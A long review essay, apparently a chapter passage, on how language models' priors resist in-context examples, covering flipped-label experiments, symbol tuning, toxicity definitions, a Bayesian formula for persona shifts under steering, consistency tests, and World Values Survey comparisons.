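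PaLM also provides the cleanest comparison of a base model with a tuned one, since Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning. With all labels flipped, PaLM's accuracy went as low as 31%, while no version of Flan-PaLM went below chance. This fits the hypothesis of Sorensen and colleagues that tuning creates priors that demonstrations can't easily override. However, text-davinci-002, from OpenAI's InstructGPT family, was also tuned to follow instructions, and it followed the flipped labels very well. The kind of tuning probably matters. Google tuned Flan-PaLM on about 1,800 language tasks, and in such tasks "positive" nearly always means positive.

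These models are several generations old, so their scores provide little evidence about current ones. The design is still useful, but a model can get a perfect score without changing what it believes about the reviews. To reliably label glowing reviews "negative", it has to recognize that the reviewers liked the film. The override therefore changes only the model's answer and relies on its knowledge of reviews staying intact. The same may happen with the six stories in the café example.

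### Labels with no meaning

Flipped labels test both whether the model can find the rule in the demonstrations and whether it can use a word against its usual meaning. To separate these abilities, the Google researchers replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning for the model to override but also provide no hint about the task.

Large models did almost as well with these labels as with ordinary ones, while small models did much worse. On hate speech, two smaller versions of OpenAI's Codex scored at about chance and the largest scored above 80%. But even the largest models relied on what they knew about language. When the researchers also swapped the words in the inputs at random, the models fell to chance on almost every task.

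On film reviews, text-curie-001, a mid-sized model, followed foo/bar labels 74 points better than flipped ones. It could learn a rule from the demonstrations, but it couldn't apply one that contradicted the labels' usual meanings. This is better evidence of a prior persisting despite the context than the results for the smallest models, which might have failed to find any rule.

Instruction tuning made flipped labels harder to follow but meaningless labels easier. With meaningless labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than the smallest PaLM. So a model that learns well from examples in general can still learn poorly from examples that contradict what it already believes.

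Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, turned the foo/bar test into a corrective training method. They further trained Flan-PaLM on prompts from 22 datasets, removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols from a set of about 30,000. Without instructions or meaningful labels, the model has to learn the task from the examples in the prompt. None of the training prompts contained flipped labels.

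Wei and colleagues then tested the models on flipped labels. They also flipped the labels used for scoring, so a high score in this test means that the model followed the demonstrations. Symbol tuning raised the scores of the three sizes of Flan-PaLM by 26.5, 33.7 and 34.0 points, which mostly brought the models from far below chance to about chance. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the average was still not significantly better than guessing.

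Results varied widely around that average. On three datasets, the tuned models followed the flipped labels much more often than chance. One of the three involved telling subjective sentences from objective ones, a task on which even small models had followed flipped labels in the earlier experiment. The test was also harder because its prompts contained only four demonstrations per label instead of 16. Symbol tuning seems to have made the models rely less on the labels' usual meanings, but it didn't reliably get them to adopt the opposite ones.

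Symbol tuning takes little compute. A thousand training steps took about 16 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. After tuning, the smallest model scored 6.3 points lower on ordinary prompts that included both instructions and meaningful labels, while the larger models scored slightly higher. Unlike the flipped-label test, symbol tuning changes the model's weights, so its results show that developers can make a model more responsive to examples, but not that a user can override a prior with a better prompt.

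### An override rate that is always zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested newer, much smaller models. He gave eight open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, between one and eight demonstrations on eight tasks. He concludes that prompts with a few examples can't override the meaning of labels in models of this size. His main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition.

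The rate would be zero for any model. It is the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped one:

P(y = y* and y = φ(y*)),

where y is the model's answer, y* is the true label and φ is the rule that flips it. If a review is positive, its flipped label is negative, and no answer can be both. A model that followed every flipped demonstration would score zero, and so would a model that ignored them all. The paper treats the result as a discovery about language models, but it follows from the definition.

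The paper also reports how often the model's answers agree with the flipped labels, which is the informative figure. After eight flipped demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct agreed with the flipped labels 52.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 51.6% on another. Without demonstrations, it had labelled more than 90% of each set correctly. The demonstrations therefore changed its answers a great deal, but agreement with the flipped labels only reached about chance level.

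These figures are for a single model. With two labels, agreement with the flipped labels is 100% minus accuracy, so readers can work out the figures for the other models from the appendix. The table covers the first set of reviews.

| Model | Accuracy, 8 correct demonstrations | Accuracy, 4 flipped | Accuracy, 8 flipped | Agreement with 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 66.4% | 37.4% | 62.6% |
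| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 68.6% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 64.7% | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90.7% | 68.0% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.8% | 80.7% | 60.9% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1% | 73.0% | 63.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 84.2% | 73.5% | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7% | 84.8% | 81.6% | 18.4% |

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B overrode the usual meaning more often than not, which contradicts the paper's conclusion. Its accuracy was still falling fast, from 66.4% with four demonstrations to 37.4% with eight, and accuracy was still falling for most of the other models too. The experiment stopped at eight demonstrations, so it can't show what these models would do after 32, the number in the Google prompts. As with PaLM, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B followed flipped labels more readily than the tuned version.

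The prompts also made an override harder in another way. Each one placed an instruction to classify the sentiment of a review as POS or NEG above the flipped demonstrations. A model that labels a glowing review POS is following that instruction, so its answer doesn't show that it couldn't learn from the demonstrations. The Google researchers used a bare template of inputs and outputs, so their demonstrations had less to contradict.

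On hate speech, four of the eight models scored below 50% after eight flipped demonstrations. Three of those four had already scored 41.3% or less with no demonstrations, so the low scores alone don't show an override. Comparing flipped demonstrations with correct ones is a better test. Qwen2.5 scored 78.1% after eight correct demonstrations and 36.4% after eight flipped ones, so the labels clearly affected its answers. Those answers may have been easy to change because the model had no firm prior about what the dataset counted as hate speech.

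The strongest evidence for Krishna Kumar's view comes from tasks with more than two labels. For news topics, he shifted each label by one place, so that, for example, world news became sports and sports became business. The tuned Llama 3.1 gave the true label 43.9% of the time, the shifted label 20.8% of the time, and neither about 35% of the time. The demonstrations therefore led to unrelated wrong answers more often than to the shifted labels. But rotating four labels is an unusual rule, and eight demonstrations contain only about two examples of each label.

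### Emotions and moral judgements

A film review is usually either positive or negative, but a Reddit comment can be angry, sad and sarcastic at once, and readers may disagree about all three. A model's prior about such comments includes expectations about what people feel and how they show it. *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024) examines how much models learned from demonstrations labeled by human annotators.

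There is no obvious way to flip a set of eleven emotions, so the researchers measured what they call the pull of the prior. They first gave a model normal demonstrations and recorded its predictions for new texts. They then repeated this using demonstrations with labels drawn at random from the dataset. Random labels carry no information about which texts are angry, so these predictions should come from the model's prior. The researchers compared the normal predictions with the human labels and with the random-label predictions. If the normal predictions are closer to the random-label ones, the model learned little from the demonstrations.

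One of their measures of closeness, the Jaccard score, divides the number of labels that two answers share by the number that appear in either. If the annotators chose joy and optimism and the model chose joy and surprise, the two answers share one of three labels, so the score is 1/3.

On tweets and Reddit comments, the models' predictions were reliably closer to the random-label predictions than to the human labels. This tendency was stronger in larger models. All the models also did worse than Demux, a much smaller classifier whose weights had been trained on the datasets.

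This seems to contradict the Google experiment, in which larger models were better at overriding their priors, probably because the tasks required different kinds of learning. "Give the opposite answer" is a short rule that a capable model can infer from a few examples. The habits of a group of annotators are much harder to summarize, so the model may fall back on its prior about anger. Tuning may also account for some of the effect of size, because the two smallest models, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B, were base models, while the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters were chat versions.

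The measure probably exaggerates the prior's pull, because two sets of predictions from one model share that model's mistakes, while human labels contain disagreements that no model could predict. Even if a model learned everything it could from the demonstrations, its predictions might still be closer to the ones it made with random labels than to the annotators' labels. Chochlakis and colleagues also found that the random-label predictions varied between runs about as much as the normal ones, so they give an imprecise estimate of the prior. A useful further check would be whether switching from random to correct labels changes the predictions more than switching between two random sets.

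One possible remedy is to explain the labels. *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Maruthu Pandiyan and colleagues, 2024) added to each demonstration an expert-written chain of reasoning from the text to the label. It used the emotion labels again, along with Reddit comments that annotators had labelled with six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

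The reasoning greatly helped the smallest model on emotions but did little for the best models. The researchers again ran a scrambled version, in which neither the reasoning nor the labels belonged to the texts. In the larger models, predictions after genuine reasoning were closer to predictions after scrambled reasoning than to the human labels.

Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. Even after scrambled demonstrations, human judges found GPT-4o mini's reasoning reasonable for 81% of the moral comments and 89% of the emotional ones. However, its moral labels followed from that reasoning only 48% of the time. A plausible explanation of why a comment is angry is therefore not evidence that the model has learned what the annotators mean by anger. These models were imitating worked examples, which is different from the trained reasoning that reduced bias in some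 of the models Apsel and Jones tested.

### When the examples contradict each other

The models may instead have ignored the demonstrations because the labels were inconsistent. Datasets like these usually combine several annotators' judgements into one label, and the combined labels may not follow any rule that a model could learn. Suppose a prompt contains two equally sarcastic comments. Most of the first comment's annotators took the sarcasm for anger, and most of the second's took it for humour. The prompt then labels only the first comment angry, and a model might reasonably treat the difference as noise.

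*Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing combined labels with those of individual annotators. The comparison used five annotators from the moral dataset and six from the emotion dataset. Within each group of annotators, the prompts contained the same 45 texts in the same order, so only the labels differed.

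The models were less accurate on the combined labels than on most individual annotators' labels. Ranked against these, the combined labels fell at about the 22nd percentile for accuracy, averaged across models and groups, and at about the 33rd for agreement with the models' priors. Low initial agreement doesn't explain the whole result, because annotators who disagreed with a model's prior tended to gain more from demonstrations, while the combined labels gained less than average.

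Annotators with unusual views tended to do better than those who agreed with the majority. Of 24 correlations between agreement with the majority and either accuracy or improvement, 17 were negative, but only six of those were statistically significant, as was one positive correlation. A model's prior in these tasks is therefore not simply the majority opinion, but eleven annotators are too few to show whose opinion it reflects.

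One annotator used the label "authority" more often than the others, even when a comment mentioned just one authority figure. Demonstrations of such a clear habit should teach it to a model, and in 11 of 12 comparisons the models did predict the label better. For example, GPT-4o mini's F1 score on the label rose from 0.228 to 0.399 with ordinary demonstrations.

The researchers contrast this with "equality", a label for which they had noticed no clear habit. But the models also improved on that label in 9 of the 12 comparisons, and some of the gains were larger. The average improvement was about twice as large for "authority", which is suggestive but not decisive. The annotator also used "authority" unusually often, so a model could improve partly by predicting it more often, without learning when it applies.

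Chochlakis and colleagues say their evidence is correlational, and each test set contained 100 texts or fewer. Most models did much better on the labels of the most predictable annotator than on the combined labels, but the researchers chose that annotator after seeing the results, which makes the improvement look larger. Even then, a large gap remained between the language models and the trained classifier. Combining labels probably explains part of the models' resistance to the examples, but much of it remains unexplained.

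When the examples contradict each other, a model that keeps to its prior may be responding correctly to the evidence. To show that the prior is too strong, an experiment needs examples that follow a consistent rule, such as one person's judgements or a written definition.

### Whose definition of toxicity

Companies and researchers now use language models to label posts as toxic or hateful, and they often give the model a written definition in the prompt. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of a player who writes "you are awful at this". A gaming platform may count that as toxic because it insults another player, but many definitions of hate speech exclude it because it doesn't attack a protected group. A model that applies its own idea of toxicity instead of the definition in the prompt will get one of these cases wrong.

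Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine instruction-tuned models on five sets of comments from social media, games, news sites and forums. The models first labelled 1,000 comments from each set given only the category's name. They then labelled the same comments given the dataset's own definition, four examples, or both. The researchers also ran versions in which software chose the examples. Their main measure is the rescue rate, the share of initial errors that the extra information corrects.

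Extra information corrected 34.8% of the model's errors overall, a figure called the rescue rate. The rate fell from 51.8% when the model's stated confidence was between 60% and 70% to 20.8% when it was above 90%. A definition is therefore unlikely to change a model's answer when the model has labeled a comment toxic with high confidence.

When the nine models received the correct definition, they changed 11.3% of their answers, and their average accuracy rose from 80.3% to 82.0%. These figures imply that, for every 1,000 comments, the models got 197 wrong at first and then changed 113 answers, which fixed about 65 errors and created about 48 new ones. They were much more likely to change a wrong answer (33%) than a right one (6%), but they started with about four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so the new errors offset most of the corrections.

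A rescue rate of 100% wouldn't be desirable. The "errors" are disagreements with human labels, and some of those labels are surely mistakes that a model shouldn't repeat, whatever definition the prompt gives. The annotators may also not have followed their own written definitions closely, since a definition of hate speech taken from the Fox News comments gave slightly higher average accuracy than the datasets' own definitions.

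The researchers used such borrowed definitions to find out what models do when the prompt gives them the wrong rule. The table compares three of these definitions with the correct one. The third column shows how many answers changed from the first round, and the fourth shows whether the models used the toxic label too rarely or too often.

| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Answers changed | Bias towards the toxic label | Stated confidence |
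|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 82.0% | 11.3% | reference | 88.1% |
| Hate speech, from Fox News comments | 82.6% | 17.5% | −7.2 | 90.6% |
| Hate speech, from Twitter | 78.5% | 23.1% | −12.1 | 88.1% |
| Toxicity in games | 76.4% | 13.3% | +13.1 | 88.5% |

The definitions clearly affected how the models labelled comments. Narrow definitions, which require an attack on a protected group, made the models label fewer comments as toxic, and the broad gaming definition made them label more. On the Fox News comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on the definition, while the choice of model made a difference of only about 5 points on average. A definition moves the threshold for calling a comment toxic, but it doesn't reliably correct the judgements in which a model is most confident.

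Stated confidence hardly changed when the definition was wrong. Casanova and colleagues call this a calibration failure, though they also accept that a model can't be expected to know which policy its user intended. The second view is more convincing, because a model that correctly applies a gaming definition has good reason to be confident even if the user pasted in the wrong document. Either way, a high confidence score doesn't show that the model is applying the right rule.

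Models that readily follow corrections also follow bad instructions. Mistral Small corrected 44.2% of its initial errors, more than any other model. With the Twitter definition of hate speech, it corrected 73.7% of them but also changed 21.0% of its correct answers to wrong ones. A high correction rate is therefore not enough to recommend a model. The same caution applies to symbol tuning, which makes a model more likely to follow whatever examples it is given.

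Correcting the models over several turns didn't help much. In a separate test, the researchers continued the conversation after the first answer, adding examples, then the definition, and then a request to reconsider. By the third turn, the models had corrected only 18.7% of their errors, and 8.5% of the confident ones. That is a smaller share than single prompts usually corrected, perhaps because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to stay consistent with it. If so, a user who wants a model to apply a new definition may do better to start a new conversation than to keep correcting the model in the same one.

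The study also tried to measure the prior directly. The researchers asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then used text-comparison models to score how close the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Within a dataset, models whose explanations were closer tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.41 across 54 model-dataset pairs, confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62). Measures of whether a model had memorized the comments showed no such relationship.

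This is evidence that a match between prior and task matters, but a more capable model might both write a better definition and label comments more accurately. The analysis controlled for differences between datasets but not for the models' general ability. A stronger test would change a model's idea of toxicity through further training, then check whether its accuracy changed on the datasets that match the new idea.

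All nine models had gone through instruction tuning, so the study can't show whether they learned what counts as toxic in pretraining or in later safety training. They included GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama and Mistral, none of them a frontier model of 2026. Larger models were not consistently easier to correct. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, corrected 44.2% of its errors, while Llama 3.1 corrected 31.3% with 70 billion parameters and 37.5% with 8 billion.

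## How many examples it takes to change a model's answers

Krishna Kumar stopped at eight demonstrations with flipped labels, when most of his models were still moving towards those labels. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) used up to 128 demonstrations and proposed a formula for how many a model needs before its answer changes. The formula treats the model's default as a Bayesian prior, meaning a starting probability that evidence can outweigh.

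Each demonstration consisted of the question "Is the following statement something you would say?", a statement, and the answer yes or no. All the answers in a prompt came from one character, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. The prompt ended with a new statement, and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to the character's answer. The character would say yes to half of the 1,000 statements, so a model couldn't succeed by always answering yes.

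The main experiments used five characters that instruction-tuned models rarely play. Two were nihilists, one about life and one about morality, and the other three had the dark triad traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). Further tests used characters that models play easily, such as a person interested in science. The prior in these experiments is therefore about who is speaking, as in the persona selection model, rather than how people in general behave.

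### From Bayes' rule to a formula

Let c be the target character, c′ everything else the model might be (mostly the assistant persona), and x the demonstrations in the prompt. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the character after the demonstrations:

p(c | x) = p(c) p(x | c) / [p(c) p(x | c) + p(c′) p(x | c′)].

Here p(c) is the prior, and p(x | c) is how likely these answers would be if they came from the character. The same rule gives p(c′ | x), with the same denominator. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator and leaves the odds:

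p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)].

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)].

The last term is the evidence. If the sum is L, the probability of the character is 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), which is 50% when L is zero.

The next step is to work out how fast the evidence grows. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for every answer that contradicts it. All N answers fit the character and none fit the alternative, so the evidence should grow in proportion to N. But earlier studies had found that examples have diminishing effects. A model's loss on the nth example is roughly a constant plus A/n^α, where α is a number between 0 and 1. Adding up the A/n^α terms over N examples gives approximately

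A/(1 − α) × N^(1−α).

The researchers therefore replace N with N^(1−α) and write γ for the constant in front. If α is 0, every example counts equally. If α is 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

The equation they fitted to the data is

log posterior odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the log prior odds, and a·m is the effect of changing the model's activations directly. This effect is zero when the researchers change only the prompt. They also assume that the probability of the character equals the probability of the character's answer.

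Bayes' rule doesn't require this discount, since an ideal reasoner would count all examples equally if each gave independent information. A discount makes sense when examples overlap, as when twenty statements all express the view that life is pointless. But the researchers based its form on how models had behaved, so the formula is partly a theory and partly a description of the data.

### Why the change looks sudden

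The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a model gives a character a prior probability of 2%, so its log-odds are ln(0.02/0.98), or −3.89. Suppose also that N examples provide evidence of 0.5 × √N. After 16 examples the evidence is 2, the log-odds are −1.89, and the probability is about 13%. The log-odds reach zero when √N is 7.78, which is near 61 examples. In general, without any change to the activations, the midpoint is

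N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

The last column of the table shows what happens when the prior log-odds are higher by 1.

| Examples | Probability, prior of 2% | Probability, prior log-odds raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 13% |
| 16 | 13% | 29% |
| 32 | 26% | 48% |
| 64 | 53% | 75% |
| 128 | 85% | 94% |

Raising the prior from 2% to 5% lowers the midpoint from 61 examples to about 33, though an experimenter who used no examples might not notice the difference between the two priors.

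The change looks sudden partly because the same amount of evidence changes a probability more when it is near 50%. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 2% to only 5%, but it raises 38% to 62%. Printed answers make the change look even more sudden, because a model that always gives its more likely answer can give its default answer for 60 examples and then switch.

Graphs also make the change look more abrupt, because they often give every doubling of the number of examples the same width. There, the illustration's curve is nearly flat at first and then climbs from 26% to 85% in two doublings. But the probability rises fairly evenly with each added example, by an average of about 0.8 percentage points up to the midpoint. A smaller discount would make the change itself more abrupt. If every example counted equally and the midpoint stayed at 61, the probability would be 5% after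 16 examples and 99% after 128.

If the formula is right, a user whose 30 examples have had no visible effect may be halfway to an override.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model and character, they used every combination of 25 prompt lengths and 29 strengths of intervention on the activations. They averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random prompts for each combination, then fitted the constants a, b, γ and α to the 725 averages.

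The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out data for Llama and Qwen, and 0.97 for Gemma. The formula also predicted the midpoints well, with correlations of 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation was again 0.98, but it began to answer in character after only a few examples. With flipped financial-sentiment labels, the correlation was 0.96, though the model needed substantially more examples to follow the labels than to take on a character.

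The fits are excellent, but the test was not very demanding. The researchers tested the formula on intervention strengths they had left out of the fit, but the fit still included every prompt length. The test therefore shows that the formula can fill in missing strengths. It doesn't show that the formula can predict a model's answers after 128 examples from its answers after up to 16, which would be more useful. Many of the averages are also close to 100%, where any S-shaped curve that levels off in the right place would fit well.

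Other formulas might fit about as well. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, earlier derived a Bayesian law with separate terms for the prior and for how efficiently a model learns from examples. Its terms were easier to interpret than those of existing scaling laws, but in experiments with GPT-2 models it only matched their accuracy, so a good fit alone doesn't show that the Bayesian explanation is correct.

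The formula was less accurate for characters with a high prior, such as the one interested in science, where the correlation was 0.87. The model already tended to give these characters' answers without any examples, so there was less change to predict, which can lower a correlation by itself. The formula may therefore not be much worse for these characters than for the nihilists.

It also describes averages better than individual prompts, as the researchers acknowledge. An average of 50% could mean that the model's answers are evenly split on every prompt, or that they have fully switched on half of the prompts and not at all on the others. The average can therefore change smoothly even if the individual conversations that users see change abruptly.

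### Changing the activations instead of the prompt

The other half of the experiment used activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did with persona vectors. In this experiment, the researchers derived the vectors by comparing answers that fit a character with answers that didn't. They could add a vector at different strengths, or subtract it to push the model away from the character.

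The model needed fewer examples when steered towards a character and more when steered away from it. In the formula, steering with strength m adds a·m to the log-odds, however many examples the prompt contains. The last column of the table shows the result when a·m is 1. Bigelow and colleagues therefore interpret steering as changing the prior and examples as evidence.

This prediction depends on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. If a character's log-odds rise in proportion to how far the activations lie along its direction, then moving the activations a fixed distance in that direction adds a fixed amount to the log-odds.

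But a constant shift could equally represent a fixed piece of evidence. A sentence at the top of the prompt describing the character might have the same effect without changing the model's prior. The formula fits both interpretations, so the results show that steering acts like a change of prior in this experiment, but not that it changes a prior stored in the model.

Steering worked mainly in one layer of each model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the formula held at steering strengths between −3 and 3 for the dark-triad characters, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the nihilists. Beyond certain strengths, the answers moved towards chance, even in prompts with many examples. Steering had no clear effect in another model, Phi-4-mini.

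### The consistency objection

Fitting a Bayesian formula to a model's answers is easier than showing that the model makes Bayesian inferences. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a requirement that any exact Bayesian predictor must meet when the order of the observations doesn't matter.

Suppose a model has read about 50 café customers and gives a probability of 0.7 that the next one will mention the extra change. It then invents 25 more customers, adds them to the prompt and predicts again. One invented group might raise the probability and another might lower it. Over many such groups, though, the average should still be 0.7, because the model has learned nothing new about real customers. This is the martingale property. For observations Z, it says that

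p(Z(n+1) = z | first n observations) = p(Z(n+k) = z | first n observations)

for every k, so from the same data the model must make the same forecast for the next customer and for the 25th after that. A model that violates it changes its mind by talking to itself. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

The tests covered Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4, using simple data with known probabilities. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. The models failed more often when they generated 100 more flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short patient records that listed a symptom and a disease.

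In a separate test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 fell more slowly with more data than a Bayesian predictor's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. They suggest that instruction tuning may be why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 on coin flips. That would fit the finding that tuned models sample poorly from distributions they can describe.

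The problem also affects research that uses models to simulate groups of people. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) considers a model that generates one person at a time and adds each to the prompt. Later people can legitimately differ from earlier ones, because the model has more information when it generates them. But if the model violates the martingale property, its predictions become incoherent, and the makeup of the group could drift for no good reason.

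Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models aren't exactly Bayesian and examine how much accuracy they lose as a result. Shuffling the observations doesn't change an exact Bayesian predictor's forecast, but it often changes a language model's. If the changes are slight, the model's forecasts can still all be close to the Bayesian one.

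They measured the models' loss in bits, where the result of a fair coin flip carries one bit. After 256 observations with two possible outcomes, Qwen2.5 7B lost only 0.020 bits per prediction compared with a Bayesian predictor, and the 14B version lost 0.011. (The researchers first adjusted the models' probabilities slightly so that none were zero.) The forecasts were also closer to Bayesian ones than to the frequencies in the prompt, especially when there were few observations. For example, copying the frequencies after a single observation would give every other outcome a probability of zero, but the models didn't do this.

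The reply is convincing for strings of digits, but it doesn't show that models weigh evidence about people equally well. More recently, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models without reasoning fail at accurate Bayesian inference, even when the correct answer is simple to calculate. After only a few experiments, their beliefs were far from those of an ideal reasoner with the same evidence. The models also didn't reliably avoid probability judgements that would let a bettor profit whatever happened. Reasoning substantially improved every model on a task called 20Q.

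Despite these objections, the formula of Bigelow and colleagues still describes average behaviour well, though this fit may depend on the averaging. Each data point combines 100 random prompts, which largely cancels out the effects of example order, one of the main ways models depart from Bayes' rule. In a single prompt, whether the same 60 examples pass the midpoint could depend on their order.

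### Statements, stories and conversations

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) replaced yes/no questions, an unusual way to learn about a character, with a list of things the character would say, followed by the cue "Another statement about myself:". They computed a typical pattern of the model's activations at the cue for each of three characters, including an agreeable person and one interested in science. They then expressed each new pattern as a weighted mixture of the three and interpreted the weights as the model's beliefs about who was speaking.

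With no statements, each weight is one third by construction. After 128 statements, the weight on the correct character in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.90 for the agreeable person and 1.04 for the one interested in science. When the researchers went back to yes/no questions, the weights correlated at 0.92 with the log-odds of the model's answers. So the activations and the answers change together, and the pattern isn't limited to yes/no questions.

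But a weight of 1.04 can't be a probability, and another result suggests that these weights aren't quite beliefs. The researchers wrote prompts of 32 statements that mixed two characters in varying proportions. The weight on one character rose almost in a straight line with its share of the statements. A Bayesian reasoner choosing between the two should be nearly certain of the character who supplied three quarters of the statements. A straight line looks more like an average of the prompt's contents. The model might also be inferring a single person with both sets of traits, which would be sensible, but the analysis doesn't include that option.

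Yan and colleagues have clearer evidence from small models that they trained from scratch on artificial data, such as rolls of three biased dice. They could calculate the correct Bayesian probabilities for this data, and the weights followed them closely. Changing the weights directly changed the model's predictions as expected. Models trained on many different dice could also predict rolls of a die they had never seen, but they did so by tracking the frequencies in the prompt, using a largely separate part of their activations.

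If large models work similarly, the Bayesian formula may apply best to characters they learned in training. Learning an invented norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because", would then depend on a different process, and the formula might be a poor predictor of how many examples that takes.

Counting examples also works only if they are all about equally informative. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), a model read stories one sentence at a time and rated how happy, sad or frightening each story was so far. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped there. The paper interprets these changes as Bayesian updating, but the evidence varies too much from one passage to the next for a simple learning curve to describe them. Likewise, one vivid story about a dishonest customer might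 affect a model more than a dozen bland ones.

Arguments between opposing sides are closer still to ordinary conversation. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models decided whether to convict over three rounds of a game with a prosecution and a defence. The large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian predictions, but all the models deviated from them, even when prompted to update in a Bayesian way.

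*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, is the most direct challenge to the formula's assumption that steering at a given strength always adds the same amount. Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied Gemma 3 27B and other models, and found a direction in the activations that separated true answers from false ones. After a few turns of role-play, answers about the topic of the conversation could move from the true side to the false side, or the reverse, while general science facts mostly stayed where they were. Steering along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

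The direction in that study represented factual accuracy, so the result doesn't refute the formula for characters in yes/no questions. But it does mean that a steering effect measured at the start of a conversation may not hold later. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a science-fiction story changed the activations much less when the prompt clearly presented it as a story. How strongly text counts as evidence therefore depends on how the prompt presents it, as well as on how much of it there is.

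## Survey answers by country and by person

Bigelow and colleagues measured how many examples it takes to move a model away from its default, but they couldn't check whether the default was accurate. With opinion surveys, researchers can check this by comparing a model's answers with those of a real population, since thousands of people have answered the same questions. They can then test how much the name of a country, or one person's earlier answers, will change the model's answers.

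### A map built from ten questions

The World Values Survey has asked people about religion, politics, family and trust since 1981. Its latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its measures to draw a map of national cultures. Eight cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. The other two cover goals for the country and the qualities children should learn.

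The map's horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance, gender equality and political participation. The vertical axis runs from traditional values (religion, obedience, national pride) to secular ones.

To place a respondent, researchers first standardize each answer by subtracting the survey's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A statistical method called principal component analysis then finds two weighted sums of the ten answers, PC1 and PC2, that capture as much of the variation between people as possible. The coordinates are

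x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01.

A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. A model answers the same ten questions, and the same weights convert its answers into a point. The straight-line distance between the model's point and a country's measures how far apart their answers are.

This compares a single respondent with an average. If 70% of a country's people answer yes, the country's average falls between yes and no, but a model that has to choose one will answer yes. Even a model that knew every country's most common answer to every question would therefore miss most countries' positions.

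### The GPT models and the country prompt

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) used this map to compare five OpenAI models with 107 countries and territories. The final version, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024, includes GPT-4o, which was released that May. The prompt told the model that it was an average human answering a survey. For every model except GPT-3, the researchers averaged the results over ten wordings of this prompt, such as "typical person" and "world citizen".

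When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 units from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. All five models leaned towards self-expression values, but they varied more on the vertical axis, with no clear trend from older to newer models.

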